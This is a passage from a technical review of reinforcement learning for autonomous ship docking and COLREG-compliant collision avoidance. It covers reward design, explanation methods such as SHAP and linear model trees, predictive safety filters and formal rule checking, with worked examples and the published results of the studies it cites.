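The developers added the last term because the penalties had led the early policy to keep the ship away from the berth, which is next to the quay, and the quay is an obstacle. The penalty for touching an obstacle is 600 points, while the rewards for closeness and heading are worth at most 2.5 points each per step. PPO discounts future rewards by 1% a step, so a ship that sat perfectly at the berth for ever would collect at most 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points from those two terms, less than it would lose in a single collision. This is a real case of nearly the same fault as in the invented example of the ferry that learned to float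 offshore.

The simulator treats the ship as a rigid body and omits wind and waves, and the reward does not account for COLREG. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), a later NTNU master's thesis that also used PPO, left currents, wind and moving obstacles to future work. A policy from either project would therefore have no experience of wind before being used on a real vessel.

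Neither of the papers on explaining the policy reports how often it docks successfully, which is the first figure an Administration would want. Gjærum and colleagues do report that every attempt ended either at the berth or in contact with an obstacle, so the final policy no longer left the vessel floating offshore. They counted any contact as a failure, although a gentle bump is usually acceptable in a real harbour, so their criterion does not distinguish a touch at 0.05 metres per second from a crash.

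### Learning to dock from demonstrations

Writing a reward like this takes a lot of trial and error, and it is easy to leave something out. An alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from examples of good docking. Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024), at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, apply it in *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*.

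The method assumes that an expert usually, but not always, takes the best route. The probability of the expert choosing a route is proportional to *e* raised to the route's total reward, so a route worth 3 points is about 2.7 times as likely as one worth 2. The training program compares how often the expert visits each spot with how often a policy based on the current reward would visit it, and raises the reward where the expert goes more often. The reward function is a neural network that takes in a small map of the surroundings and the vessel's speeds.

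The simulated harbour has eight bays, each three metres square, on two sides of a waterway, and other vessels occupy four of them at random. The researchers trained the network on 500 dockings and tested it on 50 others. The "expert" in these dockings was a path-planning program, with a conventional controller to follow its route. No human steered any of them, though the researchers describe the result as human-like. They report maps of where the vessel would probably go next, but no success rate. In one map, the vessel lies in front of an empty bay, and the map shows a strong path towards that bay and a weaker one towards an occupied bay.

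The researchers suggest using logs from real ferries and yachts. They don't discuss approval, but the logs could also help with that by giving the Submitter and the Administration a basis for judging equivalence. A few thousand logged dockings by the ferry's own masters would show how hard the ferry touches the quay and in what winds, even if no network were trained on them.

Using the same logs as training data has two drawbacks. Good masters seldom get into trouble, so the logs would contain few examples of how to get out of it. The developers would also lose the written reward function, one of the few documents a reviewer can read. The Trondheim reward fits on a page, and a careful reader might notice that it doesn't mention speed limits, an omission nobody could spot by reading a neural network.

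### Three ways to explain a command

The policy is a neural network regardless of how the developers obtain the reward. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) compares three explanation methods that the NTNU group applied to the Trondheim policy. All three produce *feature attributions*, which are estimates of how much each input contributed to a single command.

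LIME starts from the state that needs explaining and generates many similar states by changing the inputs slightly. It runs the network on each and fits a simple linear formula to the answers. If *f* is the network and *g* the formula, LIME chooses the formula that makes

Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

as small as possible. The sum runs over the generated states *z*, and the weight *π*(*z*) is larger for states close to the original. The weights in the finished formula are the explanation.

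SHAP borrows from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the command is the winnings. Let *v*(*S*) be the network's average output when the inputs in the set *S* have their actual values and the others vary. The contribution of input *i*, out of *n* inputs, is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

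summed over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is how much the output changes when *i* takes its actual value, averaged over every order in which the inputs could do so. The contributions add up to the difference between this command and the average one.

Both methods run the network on artificial states, some of which may be impossible. The distances to the berth and to the nearest obstacle are closely connected, because the berth is beside the quay. If the method sets the first to 5 metres and leaves the second at 200, the network's output is for a harbour that cannot exist. Gjærum and colleagues also cite research showing that a model can respond differently to artificial inputs, which hides a bias from the explanation. An Administration should keep this in mind if the company that trained the network also supplies the explanations.

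A linear model tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network over its whole range. Each branch of the tree compares one input with a threshold, for example "is the berth more than 60 metres away?" After a few such questions the state ends up in one of the tree's end points, or leaves. Each leaf stands for one region of the state space and has its own linear formula for each of the five commands:

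*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *c*

where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s their weights and *c* a constant. The contribution of an input is its weight times its value, as a share of the total:

*Iᵢ* = *wᵢxᵢ* / (|*w*₁*x*₁| + |*w*₂*x*₂| + … + |*wₙxₙ*|)

To build a tree, a program records many states and the policy's commands in them. It then repeatedly splits a region of states at whichever threshold most reduces the squared error of the formulas. This finds a good tree but not necessarily the best one, because the program can pass over a split that seems useless by itself but would make a useful later split possible.

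### One command, worked through

Suppose a ship is 20 metres from the berth and approaching at 0.5 metres per second. Its heading is off by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), the nearest obstacle is 10 metres away, and the other inputs are zero. For these inputs, the tree leads to a leaf whose formula for one thruster has the weights below and a constant of −2 kN. A positive force pushes the ship towards the berth. The numbers are illustrative.

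| Input | Value | Weight | Weight × value | Share | SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to berth | 20 m | 0.8 | +16 kN | +31% | −16 kN |
| Forward speed | 0.5 m/s | −60 | −30 kN | −58% | +6 kN |
| Heading error | 0.05 rad | 40 | +2 kN | +4% | +2 kN |
| Distance to obstacle | 10 m | 0.4 | +4 kN | +8% | 0 kN |

The four contributions and the constant add up to −10 kN, so the thruster brakes. According to the tree, it brakes mainly because of the ship's speed.

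The last column applies SHAP to the same formula. For a linear formula with independent inputs, each SHAP contribution is the weight times the difference between the input and its average. The column assumes averages of 40 metres, 0.6 metres per second, no heading error and 10 metres. These give an average command of −2 kN. This command is 8 kN lower, so the contributions add up to −8 kN. Under SHAP, the thruster brakes because the berth is close, but it brakes *less* because the ship is slower than average.

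Both answers are valid because the tree's shares compare each input with zero, while SHAP compares it with the average. But a crew member who reads "braking because of speed" on one display and "braking because of distance" on another could easily think the displays were for different controllers. Developers who submit attributions as evidence should state the baseline they compare inputs with.

The shares also leave out the formula's constant and the path through the tree. If the constant were −50 kN instead of −2, the thruster would brake almost six times as hard, but the percentages would be the same. If a leaf's formula consists only of a constant, there is no explanation at all. The state may also have reached this leaf only because an obstacle was less than 15 metres away. The obstacle would then be the reason this formula applies, yet it gets a share of 8%. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge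 that the path matters and leave a better method to future work.

The group later worked on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the policy to act differently. In the example, the thruster would not brake if the ship were moving at 0.33 metres per second, assuming that this state belongs to the same leaf. A crew member can compare that figure with the speed display. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) notes that a method for live use must work in real time and handle large, continuous ranges of inputs and outputs, which some explanation methods struggle to do.

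### How closely the trees copy the network

The first tree had 681 leaves. For the later ones, the researchers made the program split on position and heading first, then on obstacles, and last on speeds, which is roughly the order in which a guidance system works. This produced smaller and more accurate trees. The average errors in each command were:

| Command | 681 leaves | 467 leaves | 100 leaves, ordered | 312 leaves, ordered |
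|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force, stern thruster 1 | 15.8 kN | 11.9 kN | 4.6 kN | 3.6 kN |
| Force, stern thruster 2 | 14.2 kN | 9.0 kN | 4.0 kN | 3.3 kN |
| Angle, stern thruster 1 | 16.6° | 7.9° | 3.4° | 2.5° |
| Angle, stern thruster 2 | 13.8° | 14.1° | 4.8° | 3.7° |
| Force, bow thruster | 9.1 kN | 3.8 kN | 1.8 kN | 1.3 kN |

The 681-leaf tree comes from the earlier paper, which used different test runs, so the first column is only roughly comparable with the rest. The best tree's average error is 1% to 2% of each command's range.

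The average error may hide much larger errors in some steps. For the first stern thruster, the standard deviation of the best tree's error is 7.8 kN, more than twice the average error. If the errors followed a bell curve, it would be only about 1.25 times the average. The paper doesn't report how the errors were distributed, but errors of 2 kN in 95% of steps and 33 kN in the remaining 5% would give nearly the published figures, so the explanation could be badly wrong in about one step in twenty.

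The 681-leaf tree made its largest errors at the start of an approach, far from the harbour, where they do little harm. Gjærum and colleagues also let the tree steer the simulated ship alone and compared its path with the policy's. The tree hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the policy. In most of these cases the two paths were very similar until near the end, so the researchers still consider the explanations useful. The paths differed most in the runs where the policy itself crashed, so the tree was least reliable as an explanation of the policy in the cases an accident investigator would ask about.

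The later trees are probably better in this respect, but the evidence is a handful of runs. In one difficult approach, where the ship had to reverse and then straighten up, it struck the edge of the harbour under the control of the 467-leaf tree. Gjærum and colleagues write that both ordered trees completed the approach, but their captions label those runs as failures too.

The researchers suggest using this weakness as a warning, by alerting someone when the tree and the network disagree strongly. The idea is interesting for the example ferry, which has no instrument to measure whether a situation resembles the ones in training. Its value would depend on how often it produces false alarms. Suppose the policy fails in one docking out of 1,000, and the alarm sounds in 90% of the failures and 2% of the successful dockings. The crew would then get about 22 false alarms for every real one. At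 forty dockings a day, they would get a false alarm most days. Nobody has published these rates for the Trondheim policy.

The trees are fast enough. The papers report only the time to build a tree (about two minutes for 50 leaves with the ordered method, and almost three without it), not the time per explanation. But the 312-leaf tree needs at most twelve comparisons and then about 40 multiplications, while the network itself needs about 166,000 multiplications. SHAP is far slower, because eight inputs give 256 combinations, and averaging each over 100 background states takes 25,600 runs of the network, or about 4 billion multiplications per command. The group rejected SHAP for live use partly for this reason. A modern graphics processor could probably keep up with a network this small, so the stronger objection today is that SHAP runs the network on impossible states.

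If a tree copied the policy well enough, the developers could discard the network and let the tree steer, and the explanations would then be exact. The tree would also be easier to review, because each leaf is a linear controller much like *F* = −*kx* − *dv*, which an engineer can analyse by hand. The 312-leaf tree contains about 14,000 weights and constants, which is a lot to check, though far fewer than 166,000. But its commands sometimes jump at the borders between regions, and a system that switches between stable controllers can still be unstable, so checking each leaf separately would not be enough. For now the network docks better than any of the trees, so replacing it would mean giving up some performance for a controller that is easier to check.

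### Displays for developers and operators

An accurate explanation may still be useless to the person who receives it. Gjærum and colleagues designed one display for developers and another for the seafarer or operator supervising the docking.

The developer's display plots each input's share for each command at every step, alongside the states, the commands and the gap between the tree and the network. A developer can study one docking at length and look for odd cases. With the 681-leaf tree, for example, the policy seemed to depend mostly on the ship's position relative to the berth for the first 250 steps. The shares then changed rapidly for several hundred steps, and at the berth the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle dominated.

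An operator responsible for a real ship has only seconds to read the display and has other screens to watch. The second display is therefore simpler. It draws the thruster forces on a picture of the ship and reduces the explanation to four bars, for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading. The software calculates the bars by adding up the absolute shares for all five commands, which discards their signs. If every weight and the constant in the worked example had the opposite sign, the thruster would push the ship towards the quay with 10 kN instead of braking, but the bars would be identical. Only the thruster arrows would show the operator the difference. A long velocity bar also doesn't mean that the ship is going fast, as the researchers point out.

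They did not test either display on users, but they recommend such tests. This gap is common. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) discusses an earlier review of 25 papers, which found disappointingly little testing and concluded that the explanations tended to contain too much information.

Later work has changed the explanation more than the policy. SRPE's *Explainable AI and Autonomy for the Maritime Domain* describes a project that used a surrogate model to explain the behaviour of a real unmanned vessel on the Charles River in Boston, though the vessel was not docking. Researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University have built a model that explains a ship's manoeuvres by the collision risk from each vessel nearby (Marine Link, 2025). Navigators already think in terms of collision risk, so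 they may find this easier to use than shares of a thruster command. The docking trees still appear in the literature, including in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), but their best-known results come from a simulated harbour without wind.

### Whether an explanation is evidence of safety

In the worked example, the explanation is that the thruster brakes with 10 kN because the ship is moving at 0.5 metres per second. If nothing else changes, a 40-tonne ship stops within half a metre, but a 3,000-tonne ship needs 37.5 metres, and the berth is 20 metres away. The explanation is the same for both ships. The policy may well brake harder later, but only a calculation or a test can show whether it does.

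*Trustworthy versus explainable AI in autonomous vessels*, a 2019 seminar paper by four researchers at DNV GL (now DNV), makes a distinction of this kind. It was published in the *Proceedings of the International Seminar on Safety and Security of Autonomous Vessels* (2020). One of the four, St.Clair (2019), argues in *Trust in Autonomy* that people come to trust a technology much as they trust other people or institutions, by considering what it is for and whether it is technically robust. Ferry passengers rely on the master's licence, the ferry's record and the fact that somebody is responsible, without asking the master to explain each helm order.

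DNV's researchers have kept to a similar view. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), including Jon Arne Glomsrud from the 2019 paper, write in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* that an independent tester may treat the system as a black box and judge only its behaviour. The tester still needs to understand the system, but gets that understanding by running it through many scenarios, including spot checks and known problem areas. An experienced tester then has a fair idea of what the system can and cannot do. This is close to the position of Koch and colleagues, who left explainability out of their proposed test for marine equipment.

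The strongest reason to want explanations anyway is that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Suppose the attributions show that the example ferry slows down mainly in response to the nearest obstacle, and hardly at all to the distance to the berth. It has docked perfectly in every trial because the quay has always been the nearest obstacle. The developers now know to test it with a barge moored just short of the berth, and with an obstacle sensor that fails. If the ferry passes, the test results are the evidence, and the explanation helped the developers choose the tests. Even an imperfect tree is useful for this purpose, since a misleading attribution only leads the developers to run a few unnecessary simulations.

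An explanation that goes directly into the assurance case has to meet a higher standard. DNV's method distinguishes observations of behaviour from insight into how a component works. A surrogate tree gives insight into the tree itself, so the developers would also have to show that it matches the network, with errors reported for each region instead of one average. In the last 50 metres, where high-risk decisions happen, the largest error matters more than the mean. A safety filter that blocks dangerous commands would probably be a better use of the same effort, because its protection doesn't depend on anybody understanding the network.

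Veitch and Alsos (2021) argue in *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* that most explanation methods serve developers, while passengers, people on other vessels and remote operators have different needs. A kayaker near the ferry in their example would want to know whether it has seen them, and would have no use for SHAP values. The ferry could use a light or a sound to signal that it has detected the kayak.

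This is largely compatible with the DNV GL argument. An authority can rely mainly on tests when deciding whether to approve the ferry, while the people who deal with it every day still need to know what it is about to do. The two positions conflict only if a developer offers a good display in place of test results, or cites good test results to justify giving the crew member no display.

### Whether explanations help people take over

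On the example ferry, the most important person to receive an explanation is the crew member with the override lever. A good explanation helps that person take over when the controller is about to fail and leave it alone otherwise. The closest available evidence comes from collision avoidance. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) gave nautical students and licensed navigators a simulator with several "transparency layers", which used labels, diagrams and simulations to show what the system was doing and why.

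The participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen next. But the layers did not improve their situational awareness in every respect, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. That is worrying because a supervisor has to notice when to intervene. The participants' preference also suggests that the ferry's crew member would benefit more from a forecast of the ferry's track than from four bars about the current command.

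Trust is easier to measure than good supervision, and more trust does not always mean better supervision. *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (2025) reviews studies of autonomous road vehicles, mostly to find lessons for shipping. In most cases people felt less anxious when the vehicle explained its actions, although the effect was not always statistically significant. Feeling calmer is good for passengers, but it is good in a supervisor only if the controller is trustworthy.

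Seafarers seem to form their opinion differently. SINTEF's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* reports on crews who use automatic crossing and docking systems, though nothing indicates that these are learned controllers. The crews' trust grew gradually as they saw the system perform well, and they judged it by whether it did what they would have done. Some came to rely on it too much. Other seafarers are more sceptical. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026), captains and mates on Norwegian ships worry about technical safety and want people to stay on board to handle the unexpected. Both attitudes may be reasonable, and the difference may simply be experience with a particular system on a particular route.

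The ferry's developers could test their own display cheaply. They could put crew members in a simulator, make the controller fail in a few dockings out of many, and show the explanation to only half the participants. They would record how long participants take to take over and how many takeovers are unnecessary. The time to take over determines how much clear water the ferry needs. At 1 metre per second, a display that cuts this time from 15 seconds to 10 would reduce the distance from 25 metres to 20. If reading the display instead adds three seconds, the ferry needs 28 metres, and the developers should switch the display off during the final approach.

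## Reinforcement learning for collision avoidance

The developers of the example ferry excluded other boats from the docking controller's ODD, but a controller that steers a ship through traffic has to deal with them. It must work out which traffic rule applies, manoeuvre early enough for the other crew to notice, and still reach its destination. Researchers have tried building the rules into the reward, correcting the policy's commands with a safety filter, and blocking every action that violates a formal version of the rules. These methods give progressively stronger guarantees, but the guarantees depend on assumptions that real traffic can violate.

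### The rules for two ships

COLREG gives each ship a duty that depends on how the two meet. For ships under engine power and in sight of each other, the main duties are:

| Encounter | Duty of the own ship |
|---|---|
| Head-on, on opposite or nearly opposite courses (rule 14) | Turn to starboard (right), as the other ship must too |
| Crossing, with the other ship to starboard (rule 15) | Give way, and avoid crossing ahead of the other ship if possible |
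| Crossing, with the other ship to port (left) | Stand on, which means keeping course and speed (rule 17) |
| Overtaking (rule 13) | Give way, on either side |
| Being overtaken | Stand on (rule 17) |

A give-way ship must take "early and substantial action". The stand-on ship keeps its course and speed so the other crew can predict its position. It may act once the other ship is clearly failing to give way, and it must act when the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. The rules, then new, changed this last duty to require action "to avoid" the collision (U.S. Coast Guard, 1973).

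Rules 5 and 6 of *COLREG* (2026) also require every vessel to keep a proper look-out and a safe speed. Good seamanship underlies all of these rules. Rule 2 holds a crew responsible for neglecting any precaution that seafarers would ordinarily take, and allows vessels to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A policy could therefore follow every row of the table and still breach Rule 2.

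### Why "ample time" is hard to program

Under COLREG rule 8, a ship must act in "ample time", and a change of course should be "large enough to be readily apparent" to the other ship. A watch officer interprets these phrases from experience, but a programmer has to replace them with numbers, which COLREG doesn't supply. In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) found rule 8 and the rule on safe speed so hard to quantify that they aimed to comply only with rules 14 to 16. Their choice also leaves out the stand-on duty.

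In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) apply the give-way rules to possible collisions within the next 420 seconds, require a give-way turn of at least 20 degrees, and count a meeting as head-on if it is within 5 degrees of exactly head-on. These values are sensible, but others would be defensible too. Developers would need the Administration to accept their figures before they could show that a ship has the means of complying with COLREG, as the MASS Code requires.

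The requirement for a large turn is also difficult for a program that optimises. A small, early correction may avoid the collision just as well and use less fuel, but the other crew might not notice it on their radar. The turn has to be large partly so that they can see what the ship is doing. If training penalises only collisions and delay, it does not reward the policy for making its turns easy to see.

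When three ships meet, COLREG may require one to stand on for the second and give way to the third at the same time, and it does not settle which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff therefore limit their work to two ships, and they want regulators to fill this gap before autonomous ships enter commercial service.

A hypothetical encounter shows how the designs differ. Two cargo ships, each 175 metres long, travel at 6 metres per second. The own ship heads north, the other heads west, and each is 3,000 metres from the point where their courses cross. They will collide in 500 seconds if neither manoeuvres. The other ship is to starboard, so the own ship has to give way and should pass behind it.

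### Building the rules into the reward

Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to follow a planned path without hitting land or other ships. They simulated a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship in calm water. It has 180 distance sensors with a range of 1,500 metres, and it also receives the exact velocity of the nearest moving ship in each of nine directions. At each step the policy earns

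*λ* × path reward + avoidance penalties − a small constant

unless it collides, which costs 10,000 points. The path reward is highest when the ship moves at full speed along its path. The weight *λ* falls as another ship approaches, from 0.62 at 1,500 metres to 0.08 at 500 metres, so that leaving the path costs little when traffic is close.

The reward reflects COLREG only through the avoidance penalties, and no term refers to a rule. The penalty for another ship depends on its distance, its angle and how fast it is approaching, with separate constants for the port side, the starboard side and the stern. The researchers adjusted these constants until the policy's behaviour looked right.

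The policy was tested in simple two-ship encounters, random training scenes, and three reconstructions of the Trondheim fjord area that used recorded traffic. It turned to starboard in head-on meetings and usually passed behind crossing ships, but it crossed ahead of ships that approached from more than 45 degrees, though with a good margin. The paper gives no collision rate.

The researchers also made their vessel give way in every encounter, so the policy was never trained to hold course and speed as the stand-on vessel. They reasoned that the other ships were much larger, and that rule 18 protects a vessel "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre". But under COLREG that status applies only to vessels restricted by their work, such as dredgers and cable layers, and size alone doesn't qualify a ship.

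Larsen and colleagues kept most of this reward and replaced the penalty for moving ships with a collision risk index:

risk = 0.3√(*u*₁*u*₂) + 0.3*u*₃ + 0.2*u*₄ + 0.2*u*₅

The index cannot fall below zero, and the penalty is ten times its value. The first four scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how close the ships will come (*u*₁), how soon (*u*₂), how close they are now (*u*₃), and the other ship's bearing, with more weight on the starboard side (*u*₄). The last, *u*₅, is the share of the other ship's speed directed at the own ship, and is negative when the other ship is moving away. The researchers added *u*₅ after finding that they needed a term to discourage crossing ahead.

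Suppose that the own ship waits until the other is 1,200 metres away and then turns 45 degrees, either to starboard, as it should, or to port. For simplicity, the turn is instant. Both turns lead to the same closest distance, 459 metres, but the turn to port takes the own ship across the other's bow. With the published weights and limits, the risk index is:

| Time after the turn | Turn to starboard | Turn to port |
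|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 100 seconds | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 200 seconds | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The wrong turn scores slightly better on the index at first because it moves the other ship further round towards the stern. The correct turn starts to score better after a minute or two, mostly because of *u*₅, so the policy has to learn to choose it despite its lower initial score. Reinforcement learning can do this, but nothing in the reward guarantees that it will in every encounter.

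In Larsen and colleagues' tests, the policy behaved correctly in all 100 runs each of head-on encounters, crossings from starboard and crossings from port. They don't define correct behaviour for a crossing from port, where the own ship should normally stand on. They report that the collision rate in training fell to "near zero" but give no rate for the fjord.

Krasowski and Althoff trained policies with and without the penalty designed by Meyer and colleagues, then tested them on difficult two-ship encounters. The penalty reduced collisions only from 3.13% to 2.85% of runs.

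The reward might have performed better in this comparison with different constants. Krasowski and Althoff kept the constants that Meyer and colleagues had tuned for a model with a top speed of 2 metres per second, but their own ships start at 3 to 7 metres per second. With the constants printed in the 2020 paper, the penalty for a ship to starboard *grows* with distance once that ship approaches at more than 1.75 metres per second. Even with better constants, an Administration would have to ask for evidence that they suit the traffic on a particular route.

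When a controller learns to comply only through a reward, its compliance also depends on how closely its training resembled real traffic. In one reconstruction, for example, Meyer and colleagues' vessel met a ship in a narrow channel and got lost looking for another way around, probably because it had always been able to sail around obstacles in training.

### Correcting the policy with a safety filter

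Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, placed a predictive safety filter between the policy and the thrusters of the same model ship. The policy proposes an action *u*. The filter then searches for a plan of 50 actions, half a second apart, whose first action *u*₀ makes

‖*u*₀ − *u*‖²

as small as possible. In other words, it looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that still leaves a safe path. The plan must meet four conditions:

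- the ship moves as its mathematical model predicts
- forces and speeds stay within their limits
- the ship keeps a safe distance from every obstacle throughout the plan
- at the end, it has some extra clearance and can remain near its final position

The ship carries out only the first action, and the filter then plans again. If the policy's proposal already allows a safe path, the filter does not change it. The weights penalize changes in forward thrust far more than changes in turning force, so the filter tends to steer the ship around obstacles and seldom slows it down.

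For other ships, the third condition becomes

|*p*(*t*) − (*q* + *wt*)| ≥ *l* + *d*

where *p*(*t*) is the own ship's planned position after *t* seconds, *q* is the other ship's present position, *w* its velocity, *l* its length and *d* a safe distance of 5 metres. The filter therefore assumes that every other ship will keep its course and speed for the next 25 seconds.

Without the filter, the policy collided in 2% of 100 random scenes with fixed obstacles, 4% when the scenes also had moving ships, and 5% with currents and other disturbances as well. Policies trained and tested with the filter had no collisions in any of these scenes. In a reconstruction of the Trondheim crossing, the filter reduced collisions from 17% to zero. Part of the improvement came from giving the filter each ship's exact position and velocity, which the policy did not have. When the filter had only distance sensors,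 it no longer prevented every collision with moving ships during training.

The filter also makes training safer. The policy crashed in about 40% of the early training runs with fixed obstacles when it had no filter, and never crashed when it had one. To keep the policy from relying on the filter, the researchers deducted points whenever the filter intervened. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) describes the same kind of filter, with a similar penalty, inside a vessel's digital twin.

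None of the filter's conditions contains a traffic rule, so in the crossing encounter it may correct a policy's mistake only late. Under the usual scaling law for model ships, 25 seconds for a 1:70 model corresponds to about 209 seconds at full size, and 5 metres to 350 metres. The own ship then has to stay 525 metres from the other ship, including its length. If the policy wrongly holds its course, a quarter turn to starboard with a radius of 200 metres still keeps the ships 525 metres apart if it begins 121 seconds before the collision. Since the filter makes the smallest possible change to each action, it need not intervene much before then. Vaaler and colleagues observed in their simulations that the filter acted only at the last step before a collision became unavoidable.

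Waiting that long is harmless with a fixed obstacle, but with a crossing ship it breaks the rule on early action and would alarm the other crew, who might turn as well. The filter also doesn't restrict which way the ship turns. If the policy has already begun to turn to port, the smallest correction may be a sharper turn to port, across the other ship's bow.

The filter's guarantee depends on the model of the own ship, the prediction of other ships' movements, and correct perception. The prediction failed in a reconstruction of the busy fjord entrance at Agdenes, causing the only collision in that scenario. Another ship was crossing ahead at a safe distance when it turned towards the own ship, too close for the own ship to avoid it. The test was harsh because the other ships followed recorded tracks and took no action to avoid collisions. But a real ship may also turn unexpectedly, for example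 to avoid a third vessel.

The ship collided twice more in 100 runs among the islands around Sørbuøya. In other runs there, it got stuck because every way forward would have broken the safe distance and the policy had not learned to turn back.

The mathematics also has gaps. The filter treats the distance conditions as soft, so when no plan can meet them all, it returns one that breaks some of them. The condition on the end of the plan is meant to keep the ship safe indefinitely, but it uses the other ships' positions at that moment. The own ship can safely wait beside an island, but a moving ship may later sail into the place where it is waiting. The proof that the own ship can remain near its final position covers only a simplified version of its equations, and the researchers recommend checking the full version.

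### Blocking actions that break the rules

Krasowski and Althoff write the rules themselves in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. G means "always", and F with a time interval means "at some point in this interval". With their settings, the duty to give way in a crossing is

G(crossing → F₀₋₁₃₀(turn) and F₆₀₋₂₀₀(clear))

The crossing formula applies whenever a crossing situation is about to begin and will last. It requires the own ship to turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 130 seconds and to be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds. Similar formulas cover head-on meetings and overtaking. A stand-on ship must not turn until its duty to stand on ends. Another rule overrides all of these and requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is close.

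A separate program applies the formulas at each step. It determines which rule applies, simulates the possible turns in 40-second segments, and removes every action that does not lead to a compliant manoeuvre. The policy then chooses from the remaining actions. If the own ship has to stand on, the only remaining action is to hold course and speed. If an emergency begins, a conventional controller takes over.

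In the example, the crossing rule applies 420 seconds before the ships would collide, when they are about 3,560 metres apart. The program blocks holding course, turning to port and turning gently. With the published settings, two turning rates are fast enough, and they turn the ship by 27 or 41 degrees in 40 seconds. If the other ship holds its course, the two will pass about 800 or 1,190 metres apart. Both distances are more than the required 525 metres, so the policy may pick either rate. The filter would have let the policy hold its course for another five minutes.

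The researchers created 2,000 difficult two-ship encounters and used 600 of them only for testing. They took another 49 from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast. They trained each kind of policy ten times and averaged the results:

| Policy | Created: reached goal | Created: collided | Created: violations per run | Recorded: reached goal | Recorded: collided | Recorded: violations per run |
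|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No COLREG penalty | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| COLREG penalty | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| COLREG penalty, rule check added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Trained with the rule check | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

The violation counts need careful interpretation because a stand-on ship that turns is counted once per time step and a missed give-way manoeuvre only once, though the zeros are unambiguous. Compliance reduced performance, as the policy trained with the check reached its goal slightly less often than the one with the penalty, and its runs in the created encounters lasted 19% longer on average.

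The third row shows that, in the created encounters, adding a safety filter after training nearly halved the share of runs that reached the goal. The researchers think the filter forced the policy into situations that were rare in its training. The effect was small in the recorded encounters, which were easier. Developers should therefore train and test a policy together with its filter, and do so again whenever either changes.

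### What the proof covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the ship complies with their formal rules, but not that it never collides. It had no collisions in their tests, which is a very good result. They could not prove the emergency controller correct because COLREG calls for action to prevent a collision in an emergency without defining which manoeuvre minimises the risk.

The proof also assumes that there are only two ships, on open sea with no islands or traffic lanes, that measurements are perfect, and that the controlled ship can reach any turning rate immediately. A real 175-metre ship takes time to start turning and drifts in wind and current.

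The formal rules do not match COLREG exactly. Suppose two ships are on a collision course at the same speed, and one sees the other 4 degrees to starboard. The other ship's heading is then 8 degrees from directly opposite. Under the published definitions, this is neither a crossing, because the other ship is within 5 degrees of dead ahead, nor a head-on meeting, because its heading is more than 5 degrees from opposite. No rule constrains the policy until the emergency check intervenes, whereas COLREG requires a crew in doubt to treat the meeting as head-on and turn to starboard. The proof could not have revealed this gap, because the ship complies with the formal rules. Wider limits would close it.

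The emergency check has a similar weakness. It calculates everywhere the other ship could be in the next three minutes, assuming that it never exceeds 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) or accelerates by more than 0.045 metres per second squared. Many container ships and fast ferries can exceed that speed. The acceleration limit is more restrictive. A ship moving at 6 metres per second that turns at 0.018 radians per second, one of the normal turning rates in this study, accelerates sideways at 6 × 0.018 = 0.108 metres per second squared. If the other ship were identical to the own ship, an ordinary turn could take it outside the calculated area. The study says that the limits must cover the real behaviour of ships. Developers could set them from recorded traffic, but larger limits would trigger more emergencies.

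The emergency check can also act too early. If the other ship comes from port instead, the own ship has to stand on. Meyer and colleagues' policy would give way, because it never learned anything else, and the predictive filter treats both cases the same. Krasowski and Althoff's program correctly holds the course at first. But its emergency check triggers when the other ship could steer into the own ship's path, which at the assumed limits is possible at least 250 seconds before the collision. The own ship then stops standing on while the other still has four minutes to give way.

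In this situation the emergency controller steers for a point behind the other ship's stern, which means turning to port. Under Rule 17, a stand-on ship that acts early in a crossing should avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side, if circumstances allow, because the two would turn towards each other if the other ship gave way late by turning to starboard. The formal rules omit this provision. A developer could add it, and a reviewer who knows COLREG could spot the omission by reading the formulas, which is an advantage over a reward with twenty tuned constants.

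### From the simulator to the sea

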